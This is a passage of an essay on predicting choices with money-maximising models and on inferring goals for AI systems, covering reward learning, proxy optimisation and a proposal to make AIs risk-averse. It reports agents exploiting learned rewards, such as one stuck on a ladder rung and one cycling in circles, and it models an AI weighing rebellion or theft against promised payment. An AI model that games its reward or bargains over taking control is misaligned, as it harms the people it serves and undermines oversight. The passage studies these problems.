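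The best-known evidence that money can have the opposite effect comes from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini followed ten centres for 20 weeks. After four weeks, six began fining parents 10 shekels (about $3) for collecting a child more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents roughly doubled over the next few weeks and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Gneezy and Rustichini suggested that parents had come to regard lateness as a service they could buy.

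Money-maximising parents might have done the same. Before the fine, they didn't know what would happen if they were often late, and might have feared that the centre would ask them to take their child elsewhere. They learned from the small fine that the penalty was mild, and 10 shekels was less than the price of an hour's babysitting. Gneezy and Rustichini considered this kind of explanation themselves. The sample was also small. It included hundreds of parents, but those at the same centre could influence one another, so the study effectively compared six centres with four. DellaVigna and Pope's result for tiny payments is another reason for caution. A bonus of about 2 cents for the whole task raised effort substantially, even though so small a sum might have seemed insulting. This suggests that small payments don't usually backfire, but it doesn't refute the day-care result, because people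 pressing keys for a stranger have no friendly arrangement that a payment could spoil.

### Markets and experienced traders

Economists often reply to such experiments that competition corrects people's mistakes, so the model will predict markets even if it predicts individuals badly. In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tested how much market outcomes depend on traders maximising anything. They simulated markets in which computer traders named random prices between 1 and 200. Each buyer had a value for the good, each seller had a cost, and they traded whenever a bid met or exceeded an offer.

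When Gode and Sunder let the traders make losses, the markets achieved between about 49 and 90 per cent of the largest possible gains from trade. Gode and Sunder then barred buyers from bidding above their value and sellers from asking for less than their cost. The traders still chose at random within these limits, but the markets achieved almost 99 per cent of the possible gains, about as much as markets with human traders.

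The rule works because it allows only trades that create a gain. Buyers who value the good highly can also offer higher prices, so they are more likely to get it. This result confirms the model's prediction that the market will be efficient, but it doesn't support the model's description of the traders. However, Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten later showed that with some patterns of values and costs, the random traders' average price stays far from the one that economic theory predicts.

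Gary Becker had made a similar point about shoppers in 1962. Suppose people have 100 to spend on two goods and divide it between them at random, with every division equally likely. If the first good costs 1, they buy 50 units on average, and if it costs 2, they buy 25. Average demand falls when the price rises, as the theory of consumer choice predicts, even though no shopper is trying to get good value. When a prediction follows mainly from people's budgets, its success is weak evidence about what they want.

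List's experiments show that markets also affect the traders themselves. In his swapping experiment with 148 people at a sports-card market, about 45 per cent of the dealers swapped the item they had received, close to the half that standard theory predicts, but only 23 per cent of ordinary visitors did. Visitors who traded often behaved much more like dealers than visitors who rarely traded did. Trading may teach people to stop clinging to what they own, or people who cling to things may give up trading. When List later gave some people a reason to trade over several months, they became more willing to swap, so at least some of the difference comes from experience.

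List also studied fairness among card dealers. In a laboratory-style experiment, dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered a generous price. When List sent buyers to make similar offers at real stalls, dealers from out of town, who had little local reputation to protect, did this much less. Local dealers continued to reward generous buyers, as we would expect of money-maximisers who hope for repeat business.

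These dealers are good evidence that the model can predict people who trade for a living, but not that it will predict an ordinary person choosing a pension, who gets no such practice. Gode and Sunder's result doesn't show this either, because a market can be efficient while individual traders do badly.

### How much a theory could predict

A theory that predicts badly may be leaving something out, or the behaviour may be partly unpredictable. People often give different answers when they face the same gamble twice. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes a measure that separates the two cases, which she developed with Drew Fudenberg, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan. The completeness of a theory is

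(error of a simple guess − error of the theory) / (error of a simple guess − lowest achievable error)

A simple guess could be that people value each gamble at its average payout. If many people have valued the same gambles, researchers can estimate the lowest achievable error by predicting the average answer for each one. Suppose the simple guess has an error of 100, the best possible predictor 40 and the theory 43. The theory still makes large errors, but it achieves 57 of the 60 points of possible improvement, a completeness of 95 per cent. A new theory that used the same information could therefore be only slightly more accurate.

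When researchers have too few repeated answers, they use a machine-learning method to approximate the best predictor. Liang reports that economic models are nearly complete for several simple tasks, such as predicting the certain sum that people value as much as a two-outcome gamble. The models are far from complete when people don't know the probabilities, choose between pairs of more varied gambles, or play an unfamiliar game for the first time.

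*Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics* (Camerer, 2019) describes one of the simple tasks, in which Alexander Peysakhovich and Jeffrey Naecker asked 315 people how much they would pay for each of ten gambles. A two-parameter version of prospect theory predicted the answers about as accurately as machine-learning methods that could use 175 variables. One parameter set the curvature, as γ does, and the other set how people weighted probabilities. Giving each person their own parameters roughly halved the average squared error, so assuming that everyone is alike, as economists often do with γ, made the predictions much less accurate even in this simple task.

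A high score can also mean that a theory is flexible enough to fit almost anything. To check this, Fudenberg and colleagues fitted a common version of prospect theory to randomly generated answers. Their scale runs from 0, for a theory that can fit any pattern, to 1, for one that does no better than a simple baseline. Prospect theory scored only 0.28 for gambles with two outcomes, so its success with these gambles is weak evidence that people think as it describes. The money-maximiser model has fewer parameters, so it deserves more credit than prospect theory when both predict equally well.

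### Predictors that learn from data

In 2021, Joshua Peterson and colleagues published a much larger study of choices between gambles. It covered about 10,000 pairs, enough for a neural network to learn the shape of the utility curve without assuming a formula. Another network also learned how people weight probabilities, but Liang reports that this made its predictions only slightly more accurate. The best networks in the study let the value of one gamble depend on the other gamble in the pair, which neither expected utility nor prospect theory allows. The money-maximiser model's assumption that people value each option separately may therefore be a bigger weakness than the shape of its curve.

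In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues presented Centaur, a model meant to predict behaviour in almost any psychology experiment. They built it by further training a large language model, Llama 3.1, on written transcripts of 160 experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. Centaur predicted the choices of participants left out of the training data better than specialised psychological models did in nearly every experiment. It also predicted well when the researchers changed a task's cover story or structure.

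Critics doubt that Centaur predicts people by representing how they think. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur could recall strings of 256 digits, where people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions in several tasks with an order to give the same answer every time. In some tasks, Centaur still matched the original participants' choices better than the specialised models did, although anyone following the new instructions would have chosen differently. This suggests that it had partly learned which answers usually occur in transcripts of such experiments. That is a reason to doubt its predictions in new situations, though not in more experiments of the same kind.

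Researchers have also used ordinary language models as substitutes for people. Liang describes studies in which the models' offers and replies in the ultimatum game resembled human ones. But the models' answers varied much less than people's and depended on the role the researchers assigned. A model accepted offers as low as $1 out of $100 when told to act as a mathematician, but usually demanded $50 when told to act as a legislator. A researcher who doesn't already know how people behave would have trouble choosing the right role.

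### Predicting in new conditions

Machine predictors weaken two of the original reasons for the money-maximiser model. A bank with records of a million customers can predict a new customer's choices from those of similar people, without working out what she wants or computing her best plan. A model with only γ to adjust is of little use for predicting which current customers will take up a loan much like the bank's earlier ones.

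The model may compare better with machine-learning methods when conditions change. Isaiah Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues fitted economic models and machine-learning methods to people's choices in one set of experiments on risk, then predicted choices in another. Liang reports that the machine-learning methods were more accurate within a set, but the economic models were more accurate when the new set contained different gambles. A network trained only on prizes of up to 100 dollars has no direct information about a prize of 100,000, while an economic model has a formula that applies to both.

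A formula fitted to one kind of choice can give wrong predictions about another, as Rabin showed. A γ estimated from 100-dollar bets gives much the same absurd predictions about fire insurance as the average γ estimated from car insurance. The experiments Andrews and colleagues compared also involved only choices between gambles, so economic models may not have the same advantage when people choose jobs or respond to fines.

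Researchers can combine machine learning with psychological theory. Ori Plonsky and colleagues found that giving a machine-learning method a few basic facts about each pair of gambles, such as the difference between their average payouts, reduced its squared error by more than 70 per cent. Adding 13 features suggested by psychological research reduced the remaining error by 37 per cent. In 2025 they reported that a later hybrid, which uses a psychological theory's predictions as one of its inputs, was more accurate than neural networks trained on large amounts of data and also predicted choices well in new experiments. According to that theory, people respond to average payouts but also imagine a few possible results and give them too much weight.

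An insurer could similarly give a machine-learning method the γ-based value of each policy alongside its customers' records, and use past sales to estimate how much weight that value deserves. This would help if the insurer began to offer cover for much larger losses. It would be less useful if the law stopped lenders from requiring insurance, because the insurer could not tell from the sales records or γ why customers had bought their policies.

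## What happens when a good predictor is used as a goal

An insurer can sell fire cover without knowing why its customers want it, but someone who builds a machine to act for those customers has to give it a goal. The goal in the model that best predicts their behaviour may be the wrong one, because many different goals can fit the same behaviour equally well and still call for very different actions once a machine pursues them. So even if treating people as money-maximisers predicts most of what they do, it doesn't follow that the machine should get them as much money as it can.

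### One behaviour, many goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward and a planner. The reward is what she wants, written as a number for each action in each situation. The planner is how she turns those wants into actions, including her biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward are compatible with her behaviour if the planner, given that reward, produces exactly the actions she takes.

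For any behaviour and any reward, some planner makes the two compatible. The proof is trivial, because we can choose a planner that produces the person's actual behaviour for every reward. So behaviour rules out no reward unless we assume something about how well people pursue what they want. More observation wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

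The money-maximiser is one of these pairs. Here it is beside some others that also fit the household with the 300,000 house, which buys fire cover for 900:

| What the household wants | How it turns this into action |
|---|---|
| Money, at a falling rate | Averages over outcomes with the correct odds |
| Money, at a constant rate | Treats a 1 in 500 chance of fire as 1 in 300 |
| To keep its mortgage | Does what the lender requires |
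| Nothing | Buys cover out of habit |
| As little money as possible | Uses the correct odds, then picks the worst option for its aim |

Economists disagree about the first two rows. In the studies of car insurance, customers' caution could belong in the reward, as a high γ, or in the planner, as misjudged odds.

Nobody believes the last row, but no behaviour could refute it. If p is a planner and R a reward, let −p be the planner that treats any reward as p would treat its opposite. Then

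−p(−R) = p(R)

The two reversals cancel, so the household that hates money and always blunders acts exactly like the one that likes money and never does.

When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. The reversed pair's program is hardly longer than the original's, because it adds little more than two minus signs. Some absurd pairs have programs about as short as a compatible pair can have. Every compatible pair reproduces the person's behaviour, so its program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for that behaviour. One absurd pair combines a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else with a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward. This pair adds almost nothing to the program for her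 behaviour, but it implies that she has never made a mistake.

A sensible pair is probably longer, because it has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how bad they are. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An observer has to decide how much of each price was a mistake, but such judgements differ between cultures, and even one person's answers can change over time. This part of the argument is a conjecture, since nobody has a formal definition of a sensible pair. The results also depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest program, but they would first have to know which pair is sensible.

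Observation alone can't show what a person wants. An observer also needs assumptions about what people want or what counts as a mistake, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. People must share many of them, because they often agree about what others want and when others are making mistakes. The money-maximiser model makes two very strong ones, that everyone wants money and that nobody errs in pursuing it. Its predictive success can't confirm them, because the opposite assumptions, that everyone wants to lose money and always does the reverse of what would achieve this, predict behaviour exactly as well.

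Money also appears in an example at the end of their paper. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has three kings and two tens. He can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win and have taken his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, yet Alice is behaving rationally under either one.

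We could try to settle the matter by watching Alice play when she knows Bob's cards, but only if we assume that she then acts sensibly on her aim. Or we could look at whether her decisions start from the cards or from Bob's manner. For that we would have to know which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob.

The result means that a larger record of purchases will not show a machine what people value unless the machine also assumes something about those people. It does not mean that learning human values is impossible, because no programmer would build a machine that assumed nothing about people.

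### Preferences that predict well

Charlie Steiner has proposed a way to decide which ascribed preferences to take seriously. He calls a preference "competent" if a model of the person as an agent with that preference predicts well for its complexity. One possible score is the number of bits the model saves in predicting the person, minus the number needed to describe the model. A man's preference for two bananas over one is competent if it predicts his choices whatever the time of day and however we ask him. If his answer depends on which arguments he heard first, the preference is incompetent, even if he states it sincerely.

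Steiner compares competent preferences to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. The law works well for the air in a tyre but badly for a gas about to turn into liquid, and nobody considers it fundamental. Similarly, "People take the higher of two offers" is short and reliable where the offers differ only in money, but it can't explain decisions such as marriage.

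In physics, a deeper theory explains why the gas law works and where it stops working. Steiner doesn't think there is a deeper model that contains a person's true values. He thinks there are only many models of her, each useful over some range. He suggests that a preference's domain of validity is roughly the range in which reasonable models containing some version of it agree about what she wants. If two models disagree about what she wants in some situation, that situation is outside the domain, even if they always predict the same behaviour.

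Because competence depends partly on simplicity, it seems to readmit the model in which the household hates money. Steiner rules this out by considering only models in which people look like agents with recognisably human limitations, though he admits that he can't yet define this set. His proposal therefore still needs normative assumptions, but it shows where they would go. He also warns that competence doesn't measure importance. A woman may care far more about her children than about money, yet be easier to predict about money because she deals with prices every day.

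Some readers of Steiner's work objected that people do want things in a sense that matters. One argued that anyone who builds an AI wants something from it, and that calling a result bad assumes that somebody wants something else. Another pointed out that people, unlike thermostats, can reflect on their desires, so any good model of those desires must include that ability. Steiner agreed that people want things in the ordinary sense, but he denies that the physical facts about a person determine one correct list of wants. He also thinks introspection is better at producing talk about desires than at ranking every possible state of the world.

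The objection is right that we need the idea that people have wants, since without it no machine could get those wants wrong. But this doesn't show that a person's wants settle every case. A mother can be certain that she wants her son to recover and have no view on how much of his company she would give up for a better school. The two sides can still agree that some goals are wrong because those goals conflict with something that nearly every reasonable account of the person includes.

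### A parent working overtime

Suppose the mother earns 30 an hour and her son needs treatment that costs 12,000. Over a year she works 400 hours of overtime. One observer concludes that she wants money, and another that she wants her son well. Both would have predicted the overtime, but they make different predictions when her situation changes:

| Situation | "She wants money" | "She wants her son well" |
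|---|---|---|
| The treatment costs 12,000 | Works overtime | Works overtime |
| The treatment becomes free | Goes on working overtime | Stops |
| A job abroad pays 12,000 more, but her son can't travel and needs her care | Takes the job | Refuses it |

Even in the first situation, the two observers agree only about how she earns. Once she has the 12,000, she hands it to the hospital, which makes no sense if she wants money for itself. If the first observer says that money stands in for what it buys, he has to know that she is buying treatment, and he will also expect her to stop when it becomes free.

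Suppose a programmer gives a machine the goal of making her as rich as possible. At first it finds her better-paid shifts, and she is grateful. If it also controls her bank account, it does not pay the hospital. When the treatment becomes free, it fills her evenings with more work, and when the job abroad comes up, it accepts on her behalf. The machine has pursued the same goal throughout, but that goal matched hers only while the treatment was for sale and she spent the money herself.

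Watching her in the second and third situations would reveal the first observer's mistake, although a stubborn observer could still say that she always wanted money and has become too lazy to earn it. We reject that explanation because of what we assume about mothers. New situations can help separate means from ends only if we also make assumptions like these.

### How a machine comes to value a means

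Programmers often have a machine infer its goal from people's choices, a method known as reward learning. Typically, people see two short recordings of behaviour and choose the better one. The standard method assumes that they tend to choose the recording that contains more total reward. But people also care about what is likely to happen after the recording ends. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, give the example of a chess player who cares only about winning. She prefers a stretch of play in which she captures her opponent's queen, because it makes winning more likely. A machine using the standard method may infer that she values capturing queens for its own sake.

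In their model, r(s) is the reward in situation s, and V(s) is the further reward that the person expects from s onwards. She scores a recording that runs from s₀ to s_T as

r(s₀) + r(s₁) + … + r(s_T₋₁) + V(s_T)

The standard method leaves out V.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves what a machine learns by the standard method when people choose in this way. If each choice is between two single steps from the same starting point, the reward already collected is the same on both sides, so people choose entirely by V. With unlimited data and comparisons that link every situation to every other, the machine then learns V instead of r, apart from a constant. It treats the means as worth nearly as much as the end. With longer recordings, it learns a mixture of r and V.

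Marklund and colleagues show that this can be disastrous, although giving the machine credit for making progress might seem harmless or even useful. Their example has three situations, which we can adapt to the mother by supposing that her son has a recurring illness. They wait for a place at a clinic, with a 1 in 50 chance each week that one comes up. She then has to work a week of overtime to pay for it, and a week of treatment follows before they start waiting again. The clinic will hold the place for as long as she keeps working.

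| Situation | Reward to her per week | Value, relative to waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 |
| Overtime | −1 | 95.2 |
| Treatment | 100 | 98.1 |

Overtime has a high value because treatment comes next. The best plan is to pay for the treatment after one week of overtime, which gives her an average reward of 1.90 a week. But a machine that treats the values as rewards counts 95.2 for every week of overtime, while going through with the treatment involves a long wait and averages only 3.7. So it keeps her working overtime forever and never pays the clinic. Her actual reward is then −1 a week, the worst possible average.

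The machine doesn't have to confuse the two completely. Suppose it learns the mixture

(1 − β)·r + β·V

where β is the degree of confusion. In the mother's case, a β of just over 3 per cent is enough to keep her at work. Marklund and colleagues proved that in their example any fixed β above zero, however small, leads to the worst result if the end is valuable enough and comes round rarely enough.

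The danger arises when people can rarely reach the end but can repeat an unpleasant means as often as they like. Earning money is such a means, because people can nearly always work another hour, while the ends it serves, such as a child's recovery or a daughter's wedding, may happen only once.

In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games using rewards learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The agent went to the top rung and stayed there, collecting learned reward for being close to success. Rewards written by hand have failed in a similar way. In a 1998 experiment, a simulated cyclist rewarded for getting closer to its destination learned to ride in circles around it.

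These cases show that the problem is real but not how common it is. The theorems about severe harm cover only the three-situation example, and Marklund and colleagues think their exact definition of the mixture is too strict for most real systems.

Marklund and Van Roy propose learning r and V separately. For example, suppose the mother compares two weeks that end with the same savings and her son in the same health, one with overtime and one without. V is the same for both, so if she prefers the week without overtime, the machine can conclude that she doesn't value overtime for itself. Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under their assumptions, the r recovered from such choices ranks whole futures as the person does.

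This holds even if V reflects false beliefs. Suppose she has been saving for a clinic whose treatment is worthless. An earlier method assumed that people's beliefs are correct, so it would infer that she likes the clinic. With r and V separate, the machine can learn that she wants her son well and look for a treatment that works. The theorem does assume that her choices follow from her wants and consistent beliefs about the future, so it allows her to be misinformed but not to choose knowingly against what she wants. This assumption is also normative, but much weaker than the money-maximiser model's. Precision may be the harder problem, because an imperfect separation of r from V can still leave a few per cent of confusion.

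### Leaving things out of the goal

A goal can also go wrong by leaving out some of the things a person values. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) opens with King Midas, who starved after wishing that everything he touched would turn to gold. In the paper's model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so she can't have as much of everything as she likes, and each attribute has a lowest possible level. A machine's goal includes only some of these attributes.

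They prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest level. If one were higher, the machine could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase something in its goal, so it wouldn't have settled.

Making the goal a concave function of money doesn't avoid this. The proof requires only that the goal rises with money, however slowly. If the goal depends only on money, the smallest gain in money outweighs any loss of sleep, health or company. Concavity changes which gambles the machine takes, but the machine still has no reason to stop collecting money.

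Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Total utility is highest, at 20, when each is 5. But the designers put only revenue and engagement into the goal, because the others are harder to measure. If nothing can fall below zero and the goal counts revenue and engagement equally, the machine ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. In the researchers' own simulation, total utility rose at first, then levelled off and fell.

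A total of 14.1 is worse than 20, but it might still be better than what the designers started with. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the machine eventually pushes utility below any given level if two conditions hold. The first is, roughly, that trading one attribute for another indefinitely must either exhaust the available resources or push utility below any given level. The second is that some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

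Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that this condition doesn't identify the cases that matter. The omitted attribute may not be able to fall very far. Suppose utility is the sum of happiness x and beauty y, neither can be negative, and resources limit them to

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

A machine that maximises happiness alone ends with 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. Utility falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world started with 3 units of each, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it started with 2 of each. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition holds in both cases. It does not hold whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get, although a narrow goal can still do harm in such a world.

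Neth replaces it with a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute is now above its lowest level and any possible state in which it is at that level is worse than the present. Together with the first theorem, the condition implies that a machine that settles on a final state leaves the person worse off than when it started. The mother meets the condition if no income would make up for losing her son's company altogether. Leaving out an attribute can also be harmless. If two goods cost the same and one is worth twice as much as the other, a machine that maximises only the better one does what the person would have wanted.

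These results concern the long run and set no time by which the harm must appear. They also assume that the machine can keep trading omitted attributes for the ones in its goal. A program that can only move the mother's pension between funds can't trade her time with her son for money, however hard it maximises. Money is therefore a much safer goal for a pension program than for a machine that also runs her diary and replies to her employer, even if both have the same curve.

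### Better goals and better habits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that people revise the machine's goal in stages. Each stage's goal would include the attributes where a change in resources matters most and least to the person, and the machine would hold everything else fixed. They show that under their assumptions this leads to the best possible state. Neth objects that this method requires us to measure every attribute and how much each one matters, but we left attributes out of the goal because we couldn't measure them.

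A less ambitious policy, which Neth calls "chill optimization", is to use the best goal we have and stop when things get worse. It needs much less information, but we still have to notice the decline. The mother might enjoy the higher income for years before she saw what had happened to her family, and then be unable to tell whether the machine was responsible. The policy also relies on the machine letting people switch it off.

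Steiner recommends staying inside the range where models of a person agree. Suppose nine out of ten models of someone's taste in food rate a meal at 2 out of 10, and the last rates it at 1,000. A machine that goes by the average, 101.8, would serve the meal. Giving more weight to the lowest ratings would prevent this. The same caution would have stopped the mother's machine from accepting the job abroad, because most models of her rate it badly. However, the ratings have to be on a common scale, and nobody has a good general method for comparing preferences across models. A machine that is too cautious might also reject every change that a single pessimistic model rated low.

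The most ambitious remedy is to give the machine a richer account of what people value. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* criticises preferences for leaving out people's reasons. A ranking of options can't easily represent that someone looks after her health *in order to* be present for her children. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) builds on this criticism and proposes "thick models of value", which would include such connections and distinguish lasting values from passing impulses, addictions and social pressure.

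A model of this kind could record that the mother works overtime to pay for treatment, and wants the treatment so that her son will recover. The machine could then infer that she no longer needs the overtime when treatment becomes free, without watching her stop. This addresses the confusion of means and ends more directly than any of the other remedies.

The machine still has to learn the connections, and it can't see them in her hours or bank statements, for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann give. It could ask her, and in this case her answer would probably be right, but people don't always know why they do things. Edelman and colleagues also criticise systems that store values as ordinary text, because such text lacks the structure a machine would need to reason about the values reliably. They acknowledge that their own alternative is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.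 In the meantime, a programmer who needs a working system soon can write a function of money in one line.

### Concavity as a design choice

Some researchers want to give AIs a concave utility function of money on purpose. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes that companies train their AIs to prefer, for example, a guaranteed $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. This is meant to protect people from an AI that turns out to have the wrong goals. If such an AI is indifferent to risk and thinks it has an even chance of taking over the universe, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to get it to cooperate. A sufficiently risk-averse AI would cooperate for much less.

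The proposal recommends the curve

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets how strongly the curve bends. Utility never exceeds 1, however large the prize. Suppose α is 0.01, a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of success, and the AI thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that people will keep a promise to pay it x dollars. If failing or going unpaid leaves it with nothing, it cooperates when

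0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

This requires paying about 394 dollars, or roughly 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future payments at 10 per cent a year. If α is 10,000 times smaller, the payment is 3.94 million dollars, which could still be affordable for a very productive AI.

Merton thought this kind of curve described people less plausibly than a constant γ. This doesn't count against Forethought's proposal, which is about what preferences to give AIs. Forethought chose the curve partly because an AI with such preferences doesn't become bolder as it gets richer. The proposal should be judged by whether training can produce something close to the curve and whether AIs that have it behave well.

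Forethought also points out that such an AI need not value money for its own sake. It could want to follow instructions, acquire knowledge or make paperclips, and still have a use for 394 dollars. The payment works for the same reason all four car sellers take the higher offer, and we learn just as little from it about what the recipient will do with the money.

The curve has to bend by the right amount. An AI with too high an α would rather steal for a near-certain 10 dollars than cooperate for a 51 per cent chance of 394 dollars. No payment is enough if the AI thinks a rebellion is more likely to succeed than people are to pay. How much harm it then did would depend on what it wanted the resources for, which its curve does not specify.
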